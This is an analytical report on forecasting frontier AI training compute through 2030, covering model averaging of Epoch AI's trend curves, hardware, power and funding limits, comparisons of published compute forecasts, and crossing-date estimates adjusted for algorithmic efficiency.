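Epoch AI did not average its top-ten curves, but it published enough information to do so. This report's calculation starts from the largest known run in mid-2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and applies each curve's latest growth rate for the four and a half years to the start of 2030.

We put each growth rate on the log scale, then divide the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval on that scale by 2 × 1.645 to get a standard error. For the straight line, the interval from 4.86× to 5.69× runs from 0.687 to 0.755, so the standard error is 0.068 / 3.29, or 0.021. The table covers the fits that include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

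| Curve | Yearly growth (90% interval) | Log10 growth | Standard error | Compute at the start of 2030 | BIC weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.26× (4.86–5.69) | 0.721 | 0.021 | 9 × 10²⁹ | under one in a billion |
| Line with a jump | 4.35× (3.71–5.34) | 0.638 | 0.048 | 4 × 10²⁹ | 96% |
| Kinked line | 3.33× (2.78–4.12) | 0.522 | 0.052 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 4% |

With the three models weighted equally, the average of their squared standard errors is 0.00181, which is the variance due to parameter error. The three log growth rates average 0.627, and their mean squared distance from that average is 0.00663, which is the variance due to model choice. Model choice therefore accounts for 79% of the total variance of 0.00844.

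BIC weighting gives almost no weight to the straight line and most of the weight to the line with a jump. The average parameter variance rises to 0.00233, because the line with a jump has a less certain slope than the straight line. The variance between models falls to 0.00053, or 19% of the total.

Without the two AlphaGo systems, the same calculation gives growth rates of 5.30×, 4.82× and 4.17×, and forecasts of about 9 × 10²⁹, 6 × 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

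| Data | Weights | Average parameter variance | Variance between models | Share from model choice | Central forecast for 2030 | 90% range, either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo systems | Equal | 0.00181 | 0.00663 | 79% | 3.3 × 10²⁹ | factor of 4.8 |
| With AlphaGo systems | BIC | 0.00233 | 0.00053 | 19% | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | factor of 2.5 |
| Without AlphaGo systems | Equal | 0.00189 | 0.00183 | 49% | 5.5 × 10²⁹ | factor of 2.8 |
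| Without AlphaGo systems | BIC | 0.00222 | 0.00083 | 27% | 3.7 × 10²⁹ | factor of 2.6 |

These ranges leave out process noise, so they are far too narrow to use as forecasts of actual compute. They are also calculated as if each combined distribution were normal, which is only a rough approximation for a mixture of three curves. Starting every curve from the same run removes another source of difference between them, since each fitted curve would have its own level in mid-2025. If Epoch AI's intervals are 80% intervals, as stated in its appendix text, the standard errors are larger and the four shares fall to 69%, 12%, 37% and 18%.

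### Why the shares differ so much

With the two AlphaGo systems included, the straight line and the kinked line differ by 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, about four times the typical standard error. Excluding those systems halves the gap and hardly changes the average parameter variance. Costa argues that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of the measurements as well as about a curve. Here, with the two models weighted equally, the exclusion lowers the share of the forecast spread due to model choice from 79% to 49%.

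The choice of weights matters just as much. Equal weights leave out the evidence for a slowdown, while BIC weights overstate it by treating related AI models as independent. If 100 related AI models are worth only 27 independent ones, as in the earlier test of the break, the differences in fit shrink and the parameter variances grow 3.7-fold. With BIC weights recalculated on that basis, and the break date counted as a parameter, model choice accounts for 29% of the spread with the AlphaGo systems and 26% without them. The 90% ranges widen to factors of about seven and five, respectively. Correcting for related AI models therefore increases both kinds of error, and most of the extra spread comes from the parameters.

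The share of the forecast spread due to model choice also depends on the models' prior probabilities. If a forecaster thought the kinked line three times as plausible as the line with a jump before seeing the data, the kinked line's weight would rise from 4% to 11% with the AlphaGo systems included. The share due to model choice would nearly double, from 19% to 37%. *Sticky Manifold Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo for Bayesian Model Averaging* (2026) found similar sensitivity when it extrapolated survival curves beyond the data. Replacing a uniform prior over the models with an informative one raised the probability of the log-normal model from 11% to 31%. If the straight line's BIC score is taken at face value, though, no reasonable prior would give that model much weight with the AlphaGo systems included.

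The share due to model choice also depends on which curves are candidates. Dropping the straight line from the equal-weight calculation that includes the AlphaGo systems cuts the share from 79% to 57%. Adding several near-copies of one curve would also change the result, because equal weights would give that kind of curve more influence. Dustin and Clarke discuss this problem as dilution. The calculation omits the hyperbola because Epoch AI gives no constant growth rate for it. Its BIC weight would be negligible, but including it in an equal-weight average would almost certainly widen the spread.

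Draper's other main example, the failure of O-ring seals on the space shuttle Challenger, shows how much judgement goes into such a list. Using six models, he attributed 28.5% of the variance in the estimated chance of failure at the launch temperature to model choice. Dustin and Clarke counted 24 combinations of the same variables and functional forms. Compute forecasters have fewer models to choose from. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting AI from compute, unlike weather forecasting, has few independent models and few people building them. Epoch AI chose all the curves in this calculation, compiled the data and estimated most of the compute values, so a small spread between the curves would not show that forecasters in general largely agree.

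It seems more reasonable to attribute about a quarter of the forecast spread to the choice among these three curves than 79%, because equal weights ignore how well each curve fits the data and the AlphaGo systems are unusual. If so, misestimating the growth rate causes more error than choosing the wrong curve. But all three curves assume that the latest growth rate will last until 2030, and the main reason to expect model uncertainty is that it might not.

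### How the share changes with the horizon

Model choice accounts for the same share of the forecast variance in 2026 as in 2030 if every candidate model is a pure exponential from the same starting point and process noise is left out. Over h years, errors in the growth rate and differences between the models' growth rates are both multiplied by h, so both variances grow as h² and their ratio to the total doesn't change.

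Curves that bend break this pattern. Suppose two models both start at 4.35× a year, with a standard error of 0.048 in the log growth rate. One continues at that rate, while in the other the log growth rate shrinks continuously at 10% a year, as in a Gompertz curve. With equal weights and no uncertainty about the rate of bending, the figures are:

| Years ahead | Gap between forecasts, in orders of magnitude | Share from model choice |
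|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10% |
| 4.5 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.35 | 90% |

The two curves are nearly indistinguishable after a year but differ by a factor of more than 200 after ten. One reason to include a curve like the second is that Epoch AI expects lengthening lead times to slow the growth of compute. A limit on the length of training runs would act more like a sudden drop in the growth rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for when runs reach that limit is 2025 to 2029. If the annual growth factor were divided by 1.4 from the start of 2027, the forecast for the start of 2030 would be lower by a factor of 2.7.

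With process noise, model choice's share of the forecast variance depends on the horizon even when every curve is exponential. In the equal-weight calculation with the AlphaGo systems, adding random-walk shocks of 0.3 orders of magnitude a year reduces the share to 7% after one year, 23% after four and a half and 38% after ten. It then rises slowly toward 79%, because process noise grows more slowly with the horizon than the other errors. With BIC weights, the share would be only 2% at the start of 2030. These figures use the published parameter errors, which are too small for a random walk, so they probably still overstate the share.

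### Would a larger model remove the problem?

The straight line and the kinked line are both special cases of the line with a jump. A forecaster who fitted only the line with a jump could therefore call all of this uncertainty parameter error, which makes the division between model choice and parameter error look arbitrary.

Draper recommends this kind of expansion. One of his examples is Darwin's measurements of self-fertilised and cross-fertilised plants, which Fisher had analysed assuming normal errors. In 1962, Box and Tiao replaced that assumption with a family of distributions that includes the normal and has a parameter for shape. The parameter θ in Farmer and Lafond's model of correlated shocks does the same for compute, because it connects two models, a trend with independent noise and a random walk.

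The objection is right that the share of variance due to model choice depends on how the uncertain quantities are grouped. Dustin and Clarke show that the total variance is fixed once the candidate models, their weights and their priors are fixed, so regrouping only moves variance between terms. Treating "which curve" as one more parameter would reduce the model-choice share from 79% to zero and leave the total at 0.00844.

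Fitted on its own in the ordinary way, the larger model (the line with a jump) has a 90% range of a factor of 2.3 either side of its 2030 forecast, compared with a factor of 4.8 for the equal-weight average. The average assigns a third of its probability to a growth rate that has not changed since 2010 and another third to a change without a jump, whereas an ordinary fit gives no special weight to either possibility. Exactly constant growth for fourteen years seems unlikely, but small changes are more plausible than large ones, so a prior that favoured small changes would probably be better than either method.

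A larger model can't contain every alternative. Draper gives the example of a sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes, for which a fully general model has more than 1,000 free parameters. Ten observations are too few to estimate them, so the analyst's assumptions determine the result. As a compromise, Draper suggests starting with one good model and extending it in directions the context suggests. For compute, that might mean allowing for a future break in the trend around the date when training runs stop getting longer.

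Separating model-choice error from parameter error is still useful because the two respond differently to new data. More years of steady growth would reduce the error in each curve's slope at a predictable rate. But they would do little to settle whether growth will slow at 10²⁹ FLOP if both candidate curves predict the same values up to that point.

### No direct comparison for frontier compute

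The calculation above compares deterministic curves. A fuller test would fit several stochastic processes, such as a random walk, a wandering growth rate and regime switching, to the same record of frontier compute. It would then compare the differences between their forecasts with the parameter error inside each. A non-exhaustive search found no study that does this, so this report has no results for frontier compute to compare with the 19% to 79% above.

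The most closely related papers assume a growth process without testing it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses geometric Brownian motion to describe AI capabilities in a model of a race between developers. It mentions jumps and regime switching as alternatives that would not change its qualitative results, which depend on the payoffs at the end of the race. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) studies when a laboratory should spend compute on safety. It assumes that installed compute grows exponentially at a fixed rate, doubling every six months in the main scenario, so it treats neither the growth model nor its parameters as uncertain.

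Anyone who did run the comparison would need to report more than the variance split, because the split can miss large differences in spread between models. In the earlier five-year example, the trend with independent noise, the random walk and the wandering growth rate all have the same median. The variance between their central forecasts is therefore zero, and the law of total variance assigns nothing to model choice. But averaging the three equally gives a standard deviation of 0.68 orders of magnitude, which is more than twice the trend's and about three-quarters of the wandering growth rate's.

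## Forecasts built from chips, money, power and time

Past training compute provides little information about limits that growth has yet to reach, so some forecasters instead predict each input to a training run separately and multiply the results. This lets them use facts that a fitted curve leaves out, such as the planned opening date of a data centre.

### Splitting growth into factors

The hardware formula for a single training run can also describe the frontier over time:

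C(t) = n(t) × s(t) × u(t) × d(t)

Here n is the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip, u the utilisation and d the duration of the run. Compute is the product of these four factors, so log compute is the sum of their logs, and its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of those logs.

The forecaster gives each factor's future growth a probability distribution. A computer draws a value from each distribution, multiplies the factors and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the forecast. The forecaster also has to decide which draws should be correlated. For example, a shortage of chips might lead developers to run their existing chips for longer.

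Epoch AI measured three of the factors in the largest models released since 2018.

| Factor | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Duration of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

On the log scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth in training compute, training duration for a third and chip speed for just over a quarter. Utilisation appears to have grown about 1.1× a year, based on estimates for only 22 models. Epoch AI left it out because this growth was so small.

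The three growth rates multiply to 3.6× a year, less than the 4.17× measured directly. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because the models with a known training duration aren't the same as those with a known number of chips. When it used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year. Over five years, the gap between 3.6× and 4.17× compounds to a factor of two.

Splitting growth into factors also made the past growth rate less certain. If errors in the three rates were independent, the combined rate would have a standard error of 0.057 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.036 for the direct trend. To make up for this, forecasters who use separate factors need better knowledge of where each one is heading.

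### How long a run can last

Longer runs can't go on providing a third of growth. Chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who started a very long run earlier. Suppose the useful output of a month's training grows by a factor of G each year, and a developer fixes its hardware and methods when the run begins. For a run that must finish on a given date and lasts d years, total output is proportional to

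d × G⁻ᵈ

The best length for a training run, in years, is d = 1/ln G. That is just under nine months if G is 4, 17 months if G is 2, and less than six months if G is 8. Faster progress, meaning a higher G, therefore shortens the best run. The limit is soft, since developers can add chips or change methods partway through.

Estimates of when training runs will reach nine months depend on how fast runs are assumed to lengthen. Epoch AI estimates 2027, assuming growth of 1.4× a year, but it has also published rates of 1.53× for frontier models since 2018 and 1.2× for notable models since 2010. Starting from about 100 days, a common guess for GPT-4, runs would reach nine months in 3.0 years at 1.4×, 2.4 years at 1.53× and 5.5 years at 1.2×. If runs stopped lengthening, growth in training compute would fall from 4.17× to 2.7× a year unless developers bought chips faster.

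### How long a cluster takes to build

Buying chips faster may be difficult, because larger clusters take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates how a project's lead time rises with a company's spending on compute.

| Main constraint | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
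| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Across the table, spending rises by about four orders of magnitude and lead time by four to five years, which gives the rule of one more year of lead time per tenfold increase in spending. The argument also assumes that investors fund one tenfold expansion at a time, rather than a thousandfold expansion at once, and wait to see whether the resulting product justifies the money before deciding on the next. Growth slows as these waits get longer.

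The size of the effect is very uncertain. The table is in dollars, and as chips get cheaper, ten times as much compute costs less than ten times as much money. Elsewhere in the article, Epoch AI gives a figure of eight months per tenfold increase, perhaps only four. It also projects a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030. But OpenAI's compute was already worth more than $15 billion, less than two tenfold steps from a trillion. Even if the second step took two extra years instead of one, the total delay would be under three years. The five-year delay therefore seems to need a stronger assumption than the one stated.

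There are also exceptions, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which took 122 days to build. So far, investors also appear to be committing money before they see returns. When Epoch AI made the argument, OpenAI's spending on compute had grown 2.2× in a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, puts OpenAI's growth at 3× a year and Anthropic's at 4×, though these rates may be averages over a longer period.

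The supply of new chips is growing more slowly than that, at about 2.5× a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew 4× a year while the total grew 2.5×, they would be using all the world's AI compute in about three years.

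### Money and power

Training runs also need money, and much of it comes from a few large technology companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To spend more than that cash, they have to borrow, sell shares, use up savings or earn more from AI. Growth can still continue, but lenders and shareholders have more say in it.

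PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an April 2025 projection by Epoch AI that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts (GW) of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre at about $35 billion and 1.1 GW. To reach the 2030 projection from there, cost would have to grow roughly 1.5× a year and power 1.7×. Both rates are far below the growth rate of training compute, because chips are becoming cheaper and more efficient.

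The most detailed study of such limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024. It estimates the largest training run that each of four resources would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run, in FLOP | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 GW |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 GW |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100 chips |
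| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | how much data a model can process in parallel |

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed 27 MW. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, a lower-precision number format to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

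On the supply side, Epoch AI assumed that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW. If one company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to a single run, it would have 8 GW for that run. The margin over 6 GW is narrow and depends on the difference between two larger estimates. If total capacity reached 80 GW instead of 90 GW, the amount left for AI would fall by a third, from 30 GW to 20 GW.

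The data limit has the widest range because compute rises with the square of the data. Under a common rule for efficient training, a developer uses about 20 tokens (D) per parameter (N). The formula C = 6ND then becomes C = 0.3D², so a 50-fold uncertainty about usable data becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute. The latency limit arises because a model has to process batches one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time however many chips the developer has.

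Epoch AI combined its inputs in a simulation that correlated some of them. It set the correlation between growth in power supply and growth in chip production at 0.5, since a boom would raise both, and the correlation between run length and improvement in chip efficiency at −0.7. Many of the distributions rest on Epoch AI's own guesses. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power likely to be the first constraint and chip production the second. It left open perhaps the most important question, whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that a cluster for such a run would cost.

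Of the three trend curves projected to 2030, the kinked line ends below that level and the other two end above it. But the range for power across several sites includes all three, so these limits can't rule out any of the curves.

### The limits against 2026 data

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, or grew 3.3× a year. Meta's Prometheus site held the record in June 2026, with the equivalent of 760,000 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in six months, ten times the largest known run. A lack of chips at one site therefore doesn't explain why no larger run is publicly known.

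Construction plans imply slower growth. Epoch AI expected a record of 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, no new record until October 2027, and 3.7 million by January 2028. That is growth of 2.2× a year, although companies may have plans that Epoch AI hasn't found. A nine-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation would need about 21 million H100 equivalents. To start it at the beginning of 2030, a developer would have to expand capacity by 2.4× a year from the planned 2028 level, or combine several sites. The 2024 estimate therefore still looks physically achievable, but with little room for delay.

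### Three detailed forecasts

Other forecasters have tried to predict what developers will do, not just what is feasible. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) contains the compute projections for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research by the end of 2027. Dean multiplied a 1.35× yearly improvement in chip efficiency by 1.65× yearly growth in chip production to get about 2.25× yearly growth in the world's AI compute. He expected the leading company's share to grow about 1.5× a year, so its compute would grow 3.4× a year.

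Dean then estimated how the company would divide its compute among training, experiments, data generation and serving customers. He projected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10²⁷ by February 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027. In his forecast, growth in training compute then slows because the company devotes more of its chips to automated research, not because chips run out.

Dean's spending forecast has been close so far. For 2026, he projected compute costs of $30 billion for the leading company in one table and $40 billion in another, and in the third quarter Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. But the largest training run known in July 2026, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was an eighth of what he had projected for February. Undisclosed runs could account for some of the gap. He may also have overestimated how much compute goes into a single model. He estimated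 that OpenAI used 40% of its 2024 compute for training runs and 4% for experiments, whereas Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of it went to experiments. The two may define these categories differently, but Dean labelled this part of his forecast a best guess.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, combined Dean's growth rate of 3.4× a year with the 6.3× a year at which the total training compute of notable models grew from 2017 to 2023. Giving Dean's figure three times as much weight produced a median growth rate of 4.1× a year. Kumar and Manning then divided each year's training compute among models, with the largest run taking between 5% and 50% of the total, so the size of that run varies tenfold even for a fixed total.

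Across 1,000 simulations, the median forecast was 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. The forecast for the end of 2026 was two models above 10²⁷ FLOP, with an interval of zero to five, which is still consistent with no such model being publicly known. For the end of 2028, the forecast was three models above 10²⁸ FLOP and none above 10²⁹, even at the 95th percentile. If training compute grew 5× a year from the largest known run of mid-2025, it would pass 10²⁹ FLOP before the end of 2028.

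Kumar and Manning tested several assumptions. Raising the weight on historical growth from 10% to 50% increased the median forecast of models above 10²⁵ FLOP from 150 to 195. Devoting much more of the world's compute to training appeared to raise it from 165 to 221. But the paper gives the same numbers for another test, in which smaller models receive more of the training compute, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong.

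The larger training share came from Epoch AI's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025). In this model, investment buys compute and research, compute automates work, and automation raises output, part of which pays for more compute. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the present value of people's consumption. The model includes costs for expanding too quickly, and users can add uncertainty about how much compute automation will require.

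| | Main inputs | Method | Output | Share of compute used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | Chip efficiency, chip production, company shares | Multiplies best estimates | The leading company's compute, costs and training runs to 2027 | 40%, falling to 20% by late 2027 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | Past compute growth and Dean's forecast | 1,000 simulations | Number of models above each threshold to 2028 | 40%, falling to 30% in 2027 |
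| *GATE* | Returns to automation and research, costs of expansion | A planner chooses the best investment | Paths for compute, automation and economic growth | 90%, falling to 70% in 2026 |

GATE differs from the other two because it calculates the best investment for society, which may be far from what companies can finance. In one result, the optimal choice was to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. A planner who knows that automation will pay off has no reason to build up to that sum in tenfold steps. Epoch AI, which developed GATE, called the result dubious and noted that the model doesn't explicitly include the waiting times for data centres and factories.

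The three forecasts are also only partly independent. Dean took his trend in chip efficiency from Epoch AI and checked his estimates of company chip stocks against Epoch AI's, and Kumar and Manning took most of their growth rate from Dean. If all three agreed on a date, that would be weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts.

Some older forecasts were too low. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts and experienced forecasters assessed threats to humanity, the experienced forecasters typically expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost tens of millions of dollars. Dean puts the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about $100 million. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, did better in 2024, when it projected that runs could reach 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s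 or early 2030s. By mid-2025, the largest known run had used 25 times GPT-4's compute, and growth of only 2.3× a year from there would reach the CNAS level by the start of 2030.

### GPT-5 and the division of compute

GPT-5 shows why the division of compute matters. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, if OpenAI had continued its earlier pattern. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI attributes to a decision to use a smaller model and concentrate on post-training, the later stage that improves skills such as reasoning.

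OpenAI's spending on compute roughly doubled in the year to mid-2025, so it was not short of chips overall. It seems to have moved compute from large training runs to other uses, including experiments. Such a shift can reverse much faster than a shortage, because the company already has the chips and can put them back into a large run within months.

A shift can still last if large runs stop being worthwhile. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If extra pretraining kept disappointing developers, they would have little reason to return to it, and frontier training compute would grow more slowly even as total spending rose.

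GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls its largest run, provides some evidence that compute is rising again after GPT-5, as Epoch AI had expected. If the run used 100,000 chips at Dean's figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for two to six months, at 30% to 50% utilisation, it took between 4 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 20 to 100 times GPT-4's compute. Over the three and a half years between the two models, that is growth of 2.4× to 3.8× a year. Using a lower-precision number format throughout could raise the upper figure to about 4.6×. OpenAI's largest runs therefore seem to have grown more slowly than 5× a year since GPT-4, even if GPT-5 was a temporary dip.

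### Fewer unknowns or different ones?

Detailed models move much of the uncertainty about growth into assumptions about each factor. The clearest example is the share of compute used for training, which ranges from 20% to 90% in the three forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI's power. If a forecaster considers training shares of 20%, 40% and 80% equally likely, this uncertainty alone adds 0.060 to the variance of log compute. In the earlier projection to 2030, the choice among three curves contributed 0.011 with BIC weights and 0.134 with equal weights. A forecaster who replaced the curves with a detailed model and fixed the training share at 40% would report a narrower interval without knowing any more about future compute.

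Even so, an explicit assumption is easier to check than the shape of a curve. If OpenAI published how it divides its compute, forecasters could correct the share they assume goes to training without waiting years for new models. Errors in the assumed correlations between factors are harder to correct. A fall in investor confidence would reduce chip orders, construction and spending on training together, but a simulation that sampled them independently would give such a collapse a probability close to zero.

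Detailed models are most useful over the next two years or so, because the largest data centres of 2028 are already in companies' plans. A nine-month training run from January 2028 at the planned site with 3.7 million H100 equivalents would reach 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 40% utilisation. For that September, the kinked line predicts 2.5 × 10²⁸, the line with a jump 6 × 10²⁸ and the straight line 1.1 × 10²⁹. Using the coarser number format would double the run's compute, which would be enough to reach the prediction of the line with a jump but not that of the straight line. Unless developers combine several of the largest sites or find capacity that Epoch AI hasn't counted, growth of 5.3× a year will probably not last until late 2028.

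## From a compute forecast to a date

A crossing date is when frontier training compute first reaches a stated level. The straight line fitted to Epoch AI's top-ten models, starting from the largest known run of mid-2025 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, reaches 10²⁹ FLOP in September 2028. The line with a jump reaches that level in early 2029, and the kinked line in late 2029. Planned data centres make the September 2028 date doubtful, and all three dates leave out the random part of growth.

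### Waiting times and their spread

If a growth model has no random part, the waiting time is the distance to the target level divided by the growth rate, both on the log scale. From 5 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP is a factor of 200, or 2.30 orders of magnitude. The line with a jump grows 0.638 orders of magnitude a year, so it reaches 10²⁹ FLOP in 3.6 years.

If the growth model has a random part, a forecaster can simulate thousands of paths and record when each one first reaches the level. The share of paths that have crossed by a given date is the probability of crossing by then. That probability is higher than the probability that compute is above the level on that date, because some paths cross and then fall back. With growth of 4.35× a year and yearly noise of 0.3 orders of magnitude, half of random-walk paths are above 10²⁹ FLOP in early February 2029, but 55% have crossed it by then.

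For a random walk in continuous time, there are exact formulas. If a is the distance to the level, d the drift and s the yearly noise, then

mean waiting time = a/d

variance of the waiting time = as²/d³

Over a wait of a/d years, the yearly shocks add up to a variance of as²/d in log compute. An error of x in log compute moves the date by x/d years, so dividing this variance by d² gives the variance of the date, as²/d³.

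Slower growth makes the date less certain because there are more years in which shocks can occur, and because compute takes longer to recover from each one. A setback of 0.3 orders of magnitude delays the date by five months if compute grows 5.26× a year, and by seven months if it grows 3.33× a year. Halving the drift multiplies the variance of the date by eight.

| Yearly growth | Mean crossing date for 10²⁹ FLOP | Standard deviation | 90% range |
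|---|---|---|---|
| 5.26× | September 2028 | 9 months | August 2027 to January 2030 |
| 4.35× | early February 2029 | 11 months | November 2027 to September 2030 |
| 3.33× | late November 2029 | 14 months | March 2028 to February 2032 |

The early ends of these ranges are too early because a random walk does not include physical limits on compute, such as the size of the data centres planned for 2028.

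The choice of curve moves the mean date by 15 months. If the three curves are weighted equally, the choice accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the date, and process noise for most of the rest. The table also treats the drift as known. Estimating it from six yearly steps would raise the standard deviation at 4.35× from 11 months to about 14.

The date also depends on where the frontier is now. If the frontier stood still from mid-2025 to July 2026, as the known runs suggest, a random walk growing 4.35× a year would reach 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030 instead of early 2029, because it would start in July 2026 from the mid-2025 level. A fixed trend would still give early 2029. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra raised the frontier. If it used 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the top of the range estimated earlier, the random walk's mean date is spring 2029. If it used no more than the previous record, the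 mean date is spring 2030.

### Levels that compute may never reach

A mean crossing date exists only if compute is certain to reach the level eventually. Suppose a forecaster sees a 25% chance of a ceiling below 10²⁹ FLOP and otherwise expects the random walk at 4.35× a year. A quarter of the simulated paths never cross, so the average waiting time is infinite. The median moves only from January to May 2029, but the 80th percentile doesn't exist because only 75% of paths cross. Averaging just those paths would give a date that holds only if there is no such ceiling. Even a small chance of zero or negative growth makes the mean infinite, so medians and percentiles are safer to report.

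Epoch AI dealt with this problem in a 2023 model of when AI might cause a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The model multiplied projected spending, computing power per dollar and improvements in algorithms. It capped spending at a share of world output and also capped the total gain from better algorithms. The probability of arrival was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, but only 91% by 2100. The median was 2029 and the 90th percentile was 2084. Until January 2024, Epoch AI rescaled the distribution so that all of it fell before 2100, which excluded the possibility that such AI would arrive later or never.

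### Why a compute level is only a proxy for capability

A planner worried about a dangerous capability can use a compute level as a stand-in for it, but only a rough one, because a newer model such as GPT-5 may use less compute than its predecessor. The effect of more compute also depends on how the forecaster measures capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scaling rule under which halving a model's error rate on a fixed test takes about 90 times as much training compute. If a relationship that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* holds over that range, the same increase would make the tasks that AI can complete about eight times as long.

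Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that using ten times as much compute per answer improves performance roughly as much as using ten to a hundred times as much training compute. At 4.35× a year, training runs take about one and a half to three years to grow that much. The estimate is old and may not apply to all tasks. The effect of reinforcement learning is also unclear. Its operations count toward total training compute, but developers have published little about how capability rises with them, so two runs of 10²⁹ FLOP might produce very different models if they divide their compute differently between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

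The largest complication is that algorithms improve. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so if the compute needed falls to a third, efficiency triples. Multiplying training compute by efficiency gives effective compute, the amount that would have been needed to reach the same capability with the algorithms of a reference year. On the log scale, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of compute and efficiency.

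### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of the yearly improvement in efficiency range from less than 2× to 60×. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6× for a fixed amount of data and model size. The most cited estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3× for pretraining, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate 3.5× with later training stages included, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6× and a range of 1× to 50×. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), cites Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* for an estimate of 10× across all stages of training.

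MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures, 16× to 60×. They measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because later developers can train on the outputs of earlier models. These figures are more relevant to how fast a dangerous capability would spread than to when it would first appear, so 1.6× to 10× seems a more reasonable range for the frontier.

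Suppose a capability would take 10³¹ FLOP to reach with mid-2025 algorithms. The table shows when effective compute reaches that level, ignoring process noise.

| Growth of training compute | Efficiency grows 1.6× a year | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.26× | February 2030 | February 2029 | January 2028 |
| 4.35× | August 2030 | May 2029 | February 2028 |
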